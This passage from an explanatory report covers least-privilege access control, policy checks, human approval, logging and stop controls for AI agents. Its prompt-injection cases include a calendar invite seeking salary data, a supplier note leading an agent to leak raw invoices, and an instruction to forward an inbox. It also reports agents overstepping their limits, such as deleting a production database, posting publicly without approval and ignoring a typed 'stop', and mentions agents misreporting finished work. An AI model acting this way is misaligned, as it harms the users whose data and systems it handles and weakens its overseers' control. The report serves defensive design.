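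The two proposals are compatible, because an agent can keep one identity for years while using a different credential for each task. Surapani and colleagues recommend this combination. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, instead proposes making the identity itself short-lived and tying it to the signature of the agent's current code and model. The signature is useful because it would let a service refuse an agent whose model had changed without approval. But an organisation can attach the signature to a credential and still keep the permanent identity, which makes it easier to find the agent's owner and review its past actions.

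Silverlock suggests starting with one agent with a limited job, such as comparing two sets of accounts each night, and replacing its permanent key with a credential for that task. A nightly job has no user waiting for an answer, so *U* has to come from whoever approved it. The organisation should assign that responsibility to a post, such as head of finance, so the job still has an owner when the person who approved it leaves.

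## How can access be limited to the task in hand?

Even a credential that lasts for one task usually permits too much, because most platforms offer only broad permissions such as "send email". An organisation can narrow them with a *policy check*, ordinary software outside the model that checks whether the agent may take a requested action. It runs after the model outputs a tool call and before the tool runs, so it can block a call that the credential permits.

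### Why an instruction is not an access control

An organisation could instead write "send reports only to the finance director" in the agent's prompt. As in the GitHub example, this would make a breach less likely but would not change what the credential permits.

Surapani and colleagues point out that nobody can verify that a model will obey its instructions whatever hostile input it receives, and that a model leaves no record of a policy decision for investigators to examine. Developers also train agents to score well on measures that only approximate what the developers want, so an agent's goal is an unreliable guide to what its user authorised. Training and instructions still help because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the access check.

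### What the check receives and how it decides

The check takes the tool's name and arguments from the model's output. It needs other sources for the rest of its information, because an injected instruction could change what the model supplies. It can get the user's identity from the sign-in system and the task from a record of the original request. Software around the model can label each piece of text with its origin as it arrives, for example as the user's instruction, a colleague's file or a stranger's email.

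Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a check built from short rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids matching calls. When the agent requests a call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tests the "allow" rules and lets the call through unchanged if one matches.
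4. It blocks the call if no rule matches.

Because of the last step, a forgotten rule causes a refusal instead of an opening for an attacker.

When Progent refuses a request, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that has made a mistake, such as asking for 50 emails when the policy allows 20. But agents in the overreach experiments often turned to more powerful tools after an error, and this message encourages them to do so. This default is safe only if the check covers every route the agent could take, including any command line. Stopping the agent after two or three refusals would be more cautious.

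Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant first tries to look up the salary, but the check blocks this because the task covers only the calendar. The assistant then tries to send an email, which the check blocks because the task does not include sending and the request came from untrusted content. No software has to recognise the invitation as malicious for either action to be blocked.

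The result depends on where the organisation puts the check:

- **Beside the model:** The check receives the tool name and arguments, but a sub-agent that calls the email tool by another path avoids it.
- **Around the email tool:** The check always receives the recipient's address, but not the fact that the address came from an invitation.
- **At the email service:** The agent cannot avoid the check, but the service receives only a valid token and an outside address. It has to allow or refuse all external email.

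Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. Cloud platforms already provide some of them. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, every call passes through a permission system that can restrict the agent to named actions and resources. The system identifies the agent's role but not the person or task behind the call, so the organisation has to add a way to identify those.

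### The September report at five levels

Suppose an accounts assistant asks an agent to "send the September report to the finance director". The agent can use the company's file store and the assistant's mailbox. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an organisation can apply least privilege: the tools the agent can see, each call it makes, the call's arguments, the data that comes back, and what the agent delegates.

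The file store and mailbox together might offer 30 tools, but this task needs only one that finds files and one that sends email. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat every tool an agent can see as temporary authority. If the agent can see a tool for sending email while it reads a stranger's message, the organisation depends on the agent to refuse any instruction injected into that message. Their method hides a high-risk tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has recorded the necessary authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient.

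On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, this stopped all the high-risk calls that the injected instructions targeted, and agents still completed tasks that needed those tools. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorisation. The software must also reject calls to hidden tools, since a model may output the name of a tool it hasn't seen in the list.

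A check on each call determines whether the current step of the task needs the tool. If the task is to email a report, the agent needs to send only once, after it has found the report. The argument rules then fix the recipient, attachment and text of the message.

The data limit is easy to overlook. To attach the report, the agent needs the file's identifier, title, month and status, but not its contents. If the model never receives the contents, it cannot leak the figures or follow an instruction hidden among them. Even a small addition to the request, such as a summary in the email, can add a lot of risk because the agent then has to read the report.

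The last level covers delegation. If the agent uses a sub-agent to find the file, the sub-agent should receive the search tool but not the email-sending tool.

The resulting policy could look like this:

```
task:     "Send the September report to the finance director"
user:     the accounts assistant, as signed in
expires:  after 15 minutes, or after one email

before the agent starts, ordinary software sets:
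    DIRECTOR = address of "finance director" in the staff directory
    FOUND    = empty list

show the agent only:  find_file, send_email

for each call:
    if the user could not do this by hand:       REFUSE
    if the task has expired:                     REFUSE

    if the tool is find_file
       and the folder is "Finance/Reports"
       and the month is "2026-09":               ALLOW
           return only identifier, title, month, status
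           add the files to FOUND

    if the tool is send_email
       and to, cc and bcc contain only DIRECTOR
       and the only attachment is one file in FOUND
       and that file's status is "final"
       and the text is the standard cover note:  ALLOW

    otherwise:                                   REFUSE, with a reason

sub-agents:  find_file only, under the same rules
```

The table shows how this policy would handle some injected instructions and mistakes.

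| What the agent tries to do | Likely cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the report to an outside address | Injected instruction | Refused, wrong recipient |
| Add an outsider as a blind copy | Injected instruction | Refused, extra recipient |
| Attach the payroll file as well | Injected instruction | Refused, extra attachment |
| Forward the whole inbox | Injected instruction | Refused, no such tool in this task |
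| Send the August report | Mistake | Refused, wrong month |
| Send a draft | Mistake | Refused, wrong status |
| Send September's sales report instead of its accounts | Mistake | Allowed if both are final and in the folder |
| Send a "final" report that contains false figures | Someone else's mistake or fraud | Allowed |
| Send to a director who left yesterday | Out-of-date directory | Allowed |
| Tell the user it sent the report when it did not | Mistake | Allowed, since this involves no tool call |

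The rules catch errors in how the agent uses the company's records, but not errors in the records themselves. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes the general point that a check can permit a call when the evidence for it is out of date. Looking up the director's address again just before sending would help only if somebody had updated the directory.

This policy is also far longer than the request. A company could reuse it each month by changing the date, but few companies could write one by hand for every task an employee might think of.

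### Rules that people write in advance

Hand-written rules work best for tasks that recur. Shi and colleagues tested such rules on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios in which injected instructions try to make the agent misuse a tool. The rules cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to zero. But the rules relied on extra knowledge about which tools to trust, which an administrator facing an unfamiliar attack may not have. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people easily make mistakes in such rules, and that the protection depends on the rules being correct and complete.

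An alternative is to write a few rules that apply to every task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which does this with *mandatory* access control, meaning that an agent cannot change the rules. An administrator labels each agent, tool and document store with attributes such as how sensitive it is. As the agents work, SEAGENT records how information moves between them, and the rules determine which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. One rule might block any path from the finance files to an external email tool, even if the information passes through several agents or requests.

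Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAGENT on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks of injected instructions. In separate tests of usefulness, agents with SEAGENT completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, with few false alarms in most scenarios. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates tools, reduced task success by up to 34% and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. In tests with several agents, SEAGENT used over 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and added little or no delay.

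These results cover only attacks. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent never exceeds its task unless hostile input prompts it to, which the PocketOS deletion contradicts. SEAGENT rules would still block a forbidden path taken by mistake, but the tests do not measure how many mistakes they would block. General labels are also a poor fit for a particular request. A rule that keeps finance files inside the company would not stop the agent from sending the September report to the wrong colleague.

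### Policies that a model generates from the request

A model can write a policy for each request, and ordinary software can then enforce it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca, in which the policy generator receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts. Instructions injected through an email should not affect the policy, because the email is not part of the trusted context. If the policy forbids an action, Conseca returns a reason, and the agent can propose something else or ask the user to confirm.

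That restriction causes trouble when the email contains the task. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, which includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack. A policy written before the agent opens Alice's email can cover finding that email, but not reading the others or posting the summary.

Progent therefore lets a model propose changes to the policy as the agent works. It compares the old and new policies with an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

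*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically applies a policy change that narrows access, meaning that the new policy allows no call the old one refused. For example, a change might restrict Slack messages to one recipient. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, which cover banking, Slack, travel and office work, only 6% of changes were expansions.

Suppose one of the emails the agent reads for its summary contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Adding the Slack tool for Alice's list and adding the email tool for the attacker are both expansions. The solver detects both but cannot determine which one the user would want, so a person or another system has to decide.

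The table gives the main results. The agents ran GPT-4o unless the table says otherwise.

| Test | How Progent obtained its policy | Attack success without Progent → with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | A model wrote it once, from the request | 39.9% → 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | A model wrote and updated it, with every expansion approved | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A model wrote and updated it, and a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% → 0% |
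| AgentDojo, agent running Claude Sonnet 4 | A model wrote and updated it, with every expansion approved | 6.8% → 0.5% |
| ASB | A model wrote and updated it, with every expansion approved | 70.3% → 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks on both benchmarks with Progent as without it. In the main tests, the researchers approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver could not block anything. The fall to 1.0% therefore shows how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not how well the solver's guarantee works. The guarantee applies only if someone can refuse an expansion. Refusing all of them gave the lowest attack success of the automatic settings, but an agent under that setting could not finish Alice's list.

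*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* makes a related criticism, that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to loosen its restrictions. Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on the policy updates, including text that told the model to permit more tools, and found only a marginal increase in attack success. Progent also decides whether an update might be needed before the model that writes policies receives the tool's result.

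The tests leave out attacks that steer an agent towards another legitimate option, such as a different hotel. They also used models from 2025 or earlier. The Claude Sonnet 4 row suggests that more resistant models benefit less from Progent, although some attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded without it. Progent also requires extra model calls: one to write the first policy, another after a tool call to decide whether the policy may need to change, and sometimes a third to write the change.

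### Choosing from existing permissions

MiniScope starts from the permissions that platforms already offer. It arranges OAuth scopes in a hierarchy based on which ones contain others, then looks for the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, it makes the final choice with an *integer program*, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number values. Each scope gets a value of 1 if the agent is granted it and 0 if not, and the program minimises the total weight assigned to the granted scopes while covering every operation in the plan.

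For example, an agent could send the September report from Gmail with `gmail.send`, `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` or the full-access scope. If the program penalizes broader scopes more heavily, it picks `gmail.send`. Nobody has to write a policy for the task, and the platform enforces the result. But Gmail has no scope for writing to only one person, so the agent could still send the report to anyone. To prevent that, MiniScope would need a second check on the call's arguments.

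*Incomparable Minima* also notes that MiniScope's description does not discuss whether the lowest-cost set is the only one. When several minimal sets would work, the costs determine which extra access the agent gets.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents untrusted content from changing the agent's plan. A model first writes a short program from the user's request alone. For the September report, it might be:

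```
report   = find_file(folder = "Finance/Reports", month = "2026-09")
director = look_up_address(role = "finance director")
send_email(to = director, attachment = report)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Text inside the report cannot add a fourth line or replace the director's address, even if it would have persuaded a model to do so. Another system, Fides, labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and uses the labels to decide which actions the data may influence.

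Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the approach depends on tools with clear meanings. It also works much better for tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as sending a report, than for tasks like Alice's to-do list, where they are not. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, whereas Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools. They have a competing system to promote, but their objection follows from how CaMeL works.

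The approaches would limit the September report in different ways:

| Approach | What it could enforce | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an administrator | Everything in the policy above | Nobody has written rules for an unusual request |
| Policy generated from the request (Conseca, Progent) | The two tools, the folder and the recipient | The model chooses the wrong folder or allows too many recipients |
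| Permission hierarchy (MiniScope) | Permission to read files and send email | The agent sends the wrong file or writes to the wrong person |
| Mandatory labels (SEAGENT) | No finance file leaves the company | The report goes to the wrong colleague |
| Tracking the origin of data (CaMeL) | The recipient's address comes only from the staff directory | The original plan is wrong |

An organisation can combine fixed rules with policies that a model generates for each task. In Progent, for example, the fixed rules take priority, so a careless policy for one task cannot permit something the organisation has forbidden for all of them. The organisation could write just a few prohibitions itself and have the model generate the rest, which would save much of the work without leaving every limit to the model.

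### Showing the agent what its access costs

All these methods restrict an agent without necessarily showing it how much access each possible plan would require. *Elastic least privilege*, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, shows the agent a price for access. The idea predates agents. In 2004 the JASON report proposed risk tokens for people in the US intelligence community, with one token representing the risk of giving an average employee with Secret clearance one day's access to one electronic document. Later proposals raised the concern that so many small decisions would burden staff, but software can show an agent a price for every action.

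Each agent has a small *baseline* of access and can borrow more within an *envelope* set by its owner. The *ceiling* bars every agent from holding certain combinations of access, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel together. Borrowed access expires automatically, and the agent can return it early. Unlike baseline access, borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and repeated requests use up more of it. If the budget runs out, the owner receives one combined request.

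The cost depends partly on how powerful the access is. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the share of that combination the session already has. With three forbidden properties, a session that has one of them has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The software refuses the third outright.

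An agent that has read the company's finance files has one of these properties, because it has handled sensitive data. If it is then given permission to send the September report, it has a second. But if it had also read a stranger's email earlier in the session, the software would refuse to let it send the report. Removing its access to the mailbox would not help, because the stranger's text would still be in its context. The agent would need a new session, which only its owner can start.

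Parkinson and colleagues present this as a proposal and leave open whether agents would use the prices reliably. Their separate experiment with privilege labels gives some reason to doubt it. But the limits don't rely on the agent's cooperation, because separate software issues the credentials and enforces the budget. An agent that ignored the prices would run out of budget sooner. An administrator sets the prices, which are not estimates of likely harm, and badly chosen ones could make risky access too easy to get or stop useful work.

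### Ambiguous requests and refused work

A policy for a task can only be as clear as the user's request. "The September report" could mean the accounts or the sales figures, and a group of companies may have several finance directors. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the agent's full context could help resolve such ambiguities, but that context may contain untrusted text. If two final reports match the request, the software should ask the user which one to send, because letting the model guess would save a few seconds but could disclose the wrong file.

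Follow-up requests are harder, because the agent needs a new policy for each one, and earlier untrusted text in its context could influence that policy. Clearing the context first is the secure option, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

A model that writes policies can also leave out access that the task needs, as leading models often did when researchers asked them to set permissions for command-line tasks. The check then refuses legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues want tests of these systems to report wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks prevented. A system that blocks every attack in tests may still fail if staff give the agent a broad exemption after a week of refusals. Before enforcing a new policy, an organisation could spend a month only recording what the policy would refuse,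 then correct the rules that would have blocked ordinary work.

Agents can also cause harm without exceeding their permissions. An attacker can word a product page so that a purchasing agent chooses that product, which it has permission to buy. An agent can combine facts from several permitted sources, such as a calendar, location records and a contact list, to infer something private that no single source contains. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of access controls and found that none limits how much an agent can learn this way in total.

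### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. If such an agent sends the September report through a webmail page, the model may output only the position of a click. A policy check can't compare that position with the finance director's address, and the same position might be "Send" on one page and "Delete" on another. Progent does not cover these agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that a future version could confine clicks to one region of the screen, but a change in page layout could then break the rule or make it permit the wrong button.

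A system called ceLLMate checks the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce. A request to send an email contains a recipient and an attachment, no matter how the agent moved the pointer. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the website's developers must provide information about what each request means for these checks to work. Predicting the right policy from the user's words also remains an open problem.

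*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, a system that relies on developers to prepare policies for each application in advance. They write the policies themselves, or generate them automatically and review the results. CSAgent checks these policies before the agent runs each function. If a check fails, it asks the user or gives the agent guidance on how to continue. This avoids the delay and risk of having a model write a policy while the agent is working, but developers have to prepare every application first.

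If an agent needs to email a report and the company has an ordinary email tool, the company should give the agent that tool and block its access to the webmail page.

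## What do human approval, logs and a stop control add?

A policy check can refuse a call that breaks a rule, but it can't determine which of two finished September reports the user meant, or whether deleting an old server is a good idea. For decisions like these, an organisation can add an *approval gate*, which holds an action until a person allows it. The organisation can also log what the agent does and give staff a control that stops the agent. An approval gate can prevent harm, while a log only helps people discover and understand it afterwards. A stop control prevents any actions the agent has not yet taken.

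### What the reviewer has to see

Before approving an action, a reviewer needs to know exactly what it is, what it applies to, what effect it will have and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the PocketOS agent had needed approval to delete the volume. The reviewer would have needed to know that the request would permanently delete the production database and its backups. A prompt for permission to send a request to Railway, followed by the volume's ID, would have been accurate but little help.

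Ordinary software should build this prompt by looking up the target in the provider's records. If the agent did mistake the volume for a staging one, its own description would have repeated the mistake. Attackers can also exploit summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

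Existing approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

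Even an exact description of one action may not be enough for a reviewer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

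They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
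| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of the last addition is uncertain. The adjusted estimate ranged from a 19.7 percentage point fall in unsafe approvals to a 3.8 point rise. Stating the combined effect did not help when the violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, each of the two fuller prompts led to seven wrong approvals out of 30. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than someone who sees one unsafe request a week.

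An approval should cover only the action shown to the approver. If the agent later changes the recipient or the attachment, the software should ask again. The Singapore Consensus recommends that an agent resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, so a request that nobody answers should expire.

### Habitual approval

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in the year. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful.

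Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own database would probably pay more attention. However, the test was equally artificial at the start and end of a session, so its artificiality doesn't easily explain the decline.

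Users examine some requests more closely, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) includes plan previews among its five practical means of oversight. Many rejections may concern the software's design rather than its safety, and an agent can depart from a plan after a user accepts it. A plan preview therefore usefully supplements approval of the riskiest steps but can't replace it.

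Systems should be designed to learn cautiously from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It also recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command could try another command that does the same thing.

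### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier model to screen actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, but missed 17% of the overeager actions in the test Tu and Tu cite.

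The 17% figure is the better guide to ordinary mistakes because it comes from actions in real sessions, though the sample is small. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval under the old system. The reviewing model refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of them, so it stopped to ask a person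 only three times.

The sample shows how much time the system saves, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. In separate tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it and that it does not guarantee security.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a harder test, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous server-management scenarios. Many of these were file edits, which auto mode can allow without consulting the classifier. The account is second-hand, and ambiguous requests are unusually difficult, but a company whose staff give vague instructions should not assume that the 17% applies to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

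### Two hundred requests a day

For example, an agent that makes 200 requests a day on 250 working days a year makes 50,000 requests a year. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 50 of them are harmful.

The company can ask a reviewer about every request, or only about those that are irreversible or affect many people or systems. Suppose ten requests a day fall into this smaller group, which includes 40 of the year's 50 harmful requests. A reviewer who approves out of habit spends 16 seconds on each request and catches 10% of the harmful ones, while an attentive reviewer spends 33 seconds and catches 80%. The times come from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and the 80% is slightly better than their best prompt achieved. The 10% is between the early and late results in Anthropic's experiment.

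| Policy and reviewer | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Irreversible or wide-reaching ones among those missed | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything, habitual | 5 | 45 | 36 | 222 |
| Ask about everything, attentive | 40 | 10 | 8 | 458 |
| Ask selectively, habitual | 4 | 46 | 36 | 11 |
| Ask selectively, attentive | 32 | 18 | 8 | 23 |

Having an attentive reviewer check every request catches the most, but few people could stay attentive through 200 a day. A more realistic comparison is between a habitual reviewer who sees every request and an attentive one who sees ten a day. The attentive reviewer misses 18 harmful requests instead of 45 and spends about a tenth of the time.

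This comparison assumes that people pay more attention when the software asks less often, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of actions let through 42%. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones.

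In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Others first set rules to allow, forbid or require approval for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

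Most of their rules were set to "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the overreach that the software asked them about. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why they approved so much. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Even so, they refused a third of the overreach they saw. In the illustrative example, asking selectively needs a detection rate of only 12.5% to catch more than a habitual reviewer who sees everything.

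Asking selectively also leaves 190 requests a day unchecked. If a classifier with Anthropic's 17% miss rate screened those, it would catch about eight of the ten harmful requests among them. If an attentive person reviewed the other requests, the company would miss about ten harmful requests in total. That is as many as if the same person had reviewed everything, but the reviewing would take 23 hours instead of 458. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless requests, it would also stop about 190 of them a year.

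### Checking the reviewers

A company can't calculate its reviewers' detection rate from real requests, because it doesn't know how many harmful ones they missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known failures to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The software must ensure that approving a planted request does nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment.

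*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, a different task or retraining. It also recommends that reviewers have relevant expertise and don't benefit from the output they approve. A developer with a deadline that afternoon is a poor choice to approve an agent's release. If the queue grows too long, the company should add reviewers or pause the less important agents so that nobody has to rush.

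### Must a person always be involved?

Two US officials disagreed about human involvement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would restrict the tools' privileges and monitor them continuously, but let them do the work and report back.

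The illustrative figures support Rojas on staffing. Ten agents that asked an attentive reviewer about everything would need more than 18 hours of review a day, compared with about 55 minutes if they asked selectively. But monitoring alone can't save a database that an agent deletes in nine seconds, so Phogat's position is stronger for irreversible actions. The officials may disagree less in practice than it sounds, because they were speaking at a public event and "in the loop" can mean anything from approving every step to checking the final result.

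Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for government AI agents, people can approve actions as they arise or watch the agent and intervene. Agencies must make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

### An engineer who followed the agent's advice

A person can also act on an agent's mistake. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes a March incident in which an engineer asked an agent to analyse a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. Only the engineer was supposed to see the reply, but the agent posted it publicly without approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it gave other staff access to company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

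The exposure lasted almost two hours, or more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew it was a bot, and that further checks would have avoided the problem.

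Clayton is right that the agent did not change anyone's access. An employee carried out the harmful step and could have stopped at any point, which is a reason to doubt the protection a person provides. In his matrix, Zeltser calls this arrangement "advisory", which sounds safer than letting an agent act. However, people often ask for advice because they lack the knowledge to judge the answer, so they may be the wrong people to review it.

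Requiring approval for the forum post would have given the engineer a chance to read the reply first, but the engineer might not have noticed the error. A check on the change would have been more reliable. Software can detect when a change would give more people access to user data and hold the change until someone responsible for that data approves it, whether an agent or a colleague suggested it.

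### What a log must record

When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did, what led to it and who allowed it. The table lists the records they need.

| What investigators need to establish | Record |
|---|---|
| Who started the task | The user, the agent, any agents in between, and the version of the model |
| What influenced the agent | Everything it read, with the source and time of each item |
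| What it tried to do | Every tool call with its exact arguments, including calls that the policy check refused |
| What authority it used | An identifier for the credential (never the secret itself), its scopes, and the policy in force |
| What a person approved | The prompt as it appeared on the screen, the decision, and how long it took |
| What changed | The service's reply and the state of the data beforehand |

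Every record of a task needs the same reference number, so that investigators can connect a message in a mailbox to a change in production an hour later. The logs should also include how long a person took to approve each action, which is easy to leave out. A long series of two-second approvals would show that nobody was reading the prompts.

TechInformed reports that government guidance on agents also recommends recording their internal reasoning. These records can help investigators follow the sequence of events, but, like the PocketOS agent's confession, they are weak evidence of why the agent acted. The guidance also recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs from independent monitoring. If an agent reports sending one email and the mail server recorded two, the company should rely on the server's log.

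The log belongs in a separate store that the agent cannot alter, as with a security agent's records. Otherwise, the mistake or injected instruction that caused the harm could also remove the evidence. A coding agent can easily edit a log file on the computer where it runs, so software outside the agent should record each action as it happens. Anthropic's classifier has a rule against disabling logging, but a classifier can miss violations, so withholding permission to disable logging is safer.

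Such a log contains copies of emails, customer details and whatever else the agent read, so few people should have access to it, and the company should delete the full text sooner than the record of actions. A log helps only if somebody reviews it, and only half of the respondents in Illumio's survey said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### What a stop control must revoke

Typing "stop" to an agent only adds text for the model to read. Summer Yue tried this while her agent was deleting her email, and it carried on. A stop control has to work outside the model. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told the Washington conference that employees responsible for an agent need "a kill switch". For this to work, it has to cover the following:

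- **Credentials:** The company revokes the agent's access tokens, refresh tokens and keys, including any that the agent created. Some access tokens work until they expire, so the company must also block the agent's requests at the connector or the service.
- **Sessions:** It signs the agent out of websites and ends its running commands and sub-agents. A sub-agent with its own token could otherwise continue the task.
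- **Queued actions:** It cancels scheduled emails, releases waiting in the deployment pipeline, and approvals that the agent has not yet used.

After stopping an agent, staff need to look for changes that remain in effect without it, such as a mailbox forwarding rule. They should keep the agent's machine and logs for investigators. Stopping can also cause damage if the agent is halfway through moving records between databases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends giving reviewers authority both to stop the agent and to roll back staged actions, which the agent has prepared but not made final.

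A person may be too slow to stop an agent. If an agent deletes one email a second and its owner takes five minutes to notice and reach the stop control, 300 emails will be gone. Ordinary software that stops the agent after 20 deletions would limit the loss to 20. Claude Code has a similar automatic limit, which stops the agent and hands control to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the session ends.

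### Prevention and discovery in five cases

The table applies the three controls to five earlier cases, assuming that each control existed and worked.

| Case | Approval gate | Log | Stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database | Could have prevented the deletion if the prompt identified the production volume | Shows which token the agent used | Too late after nine seconds |
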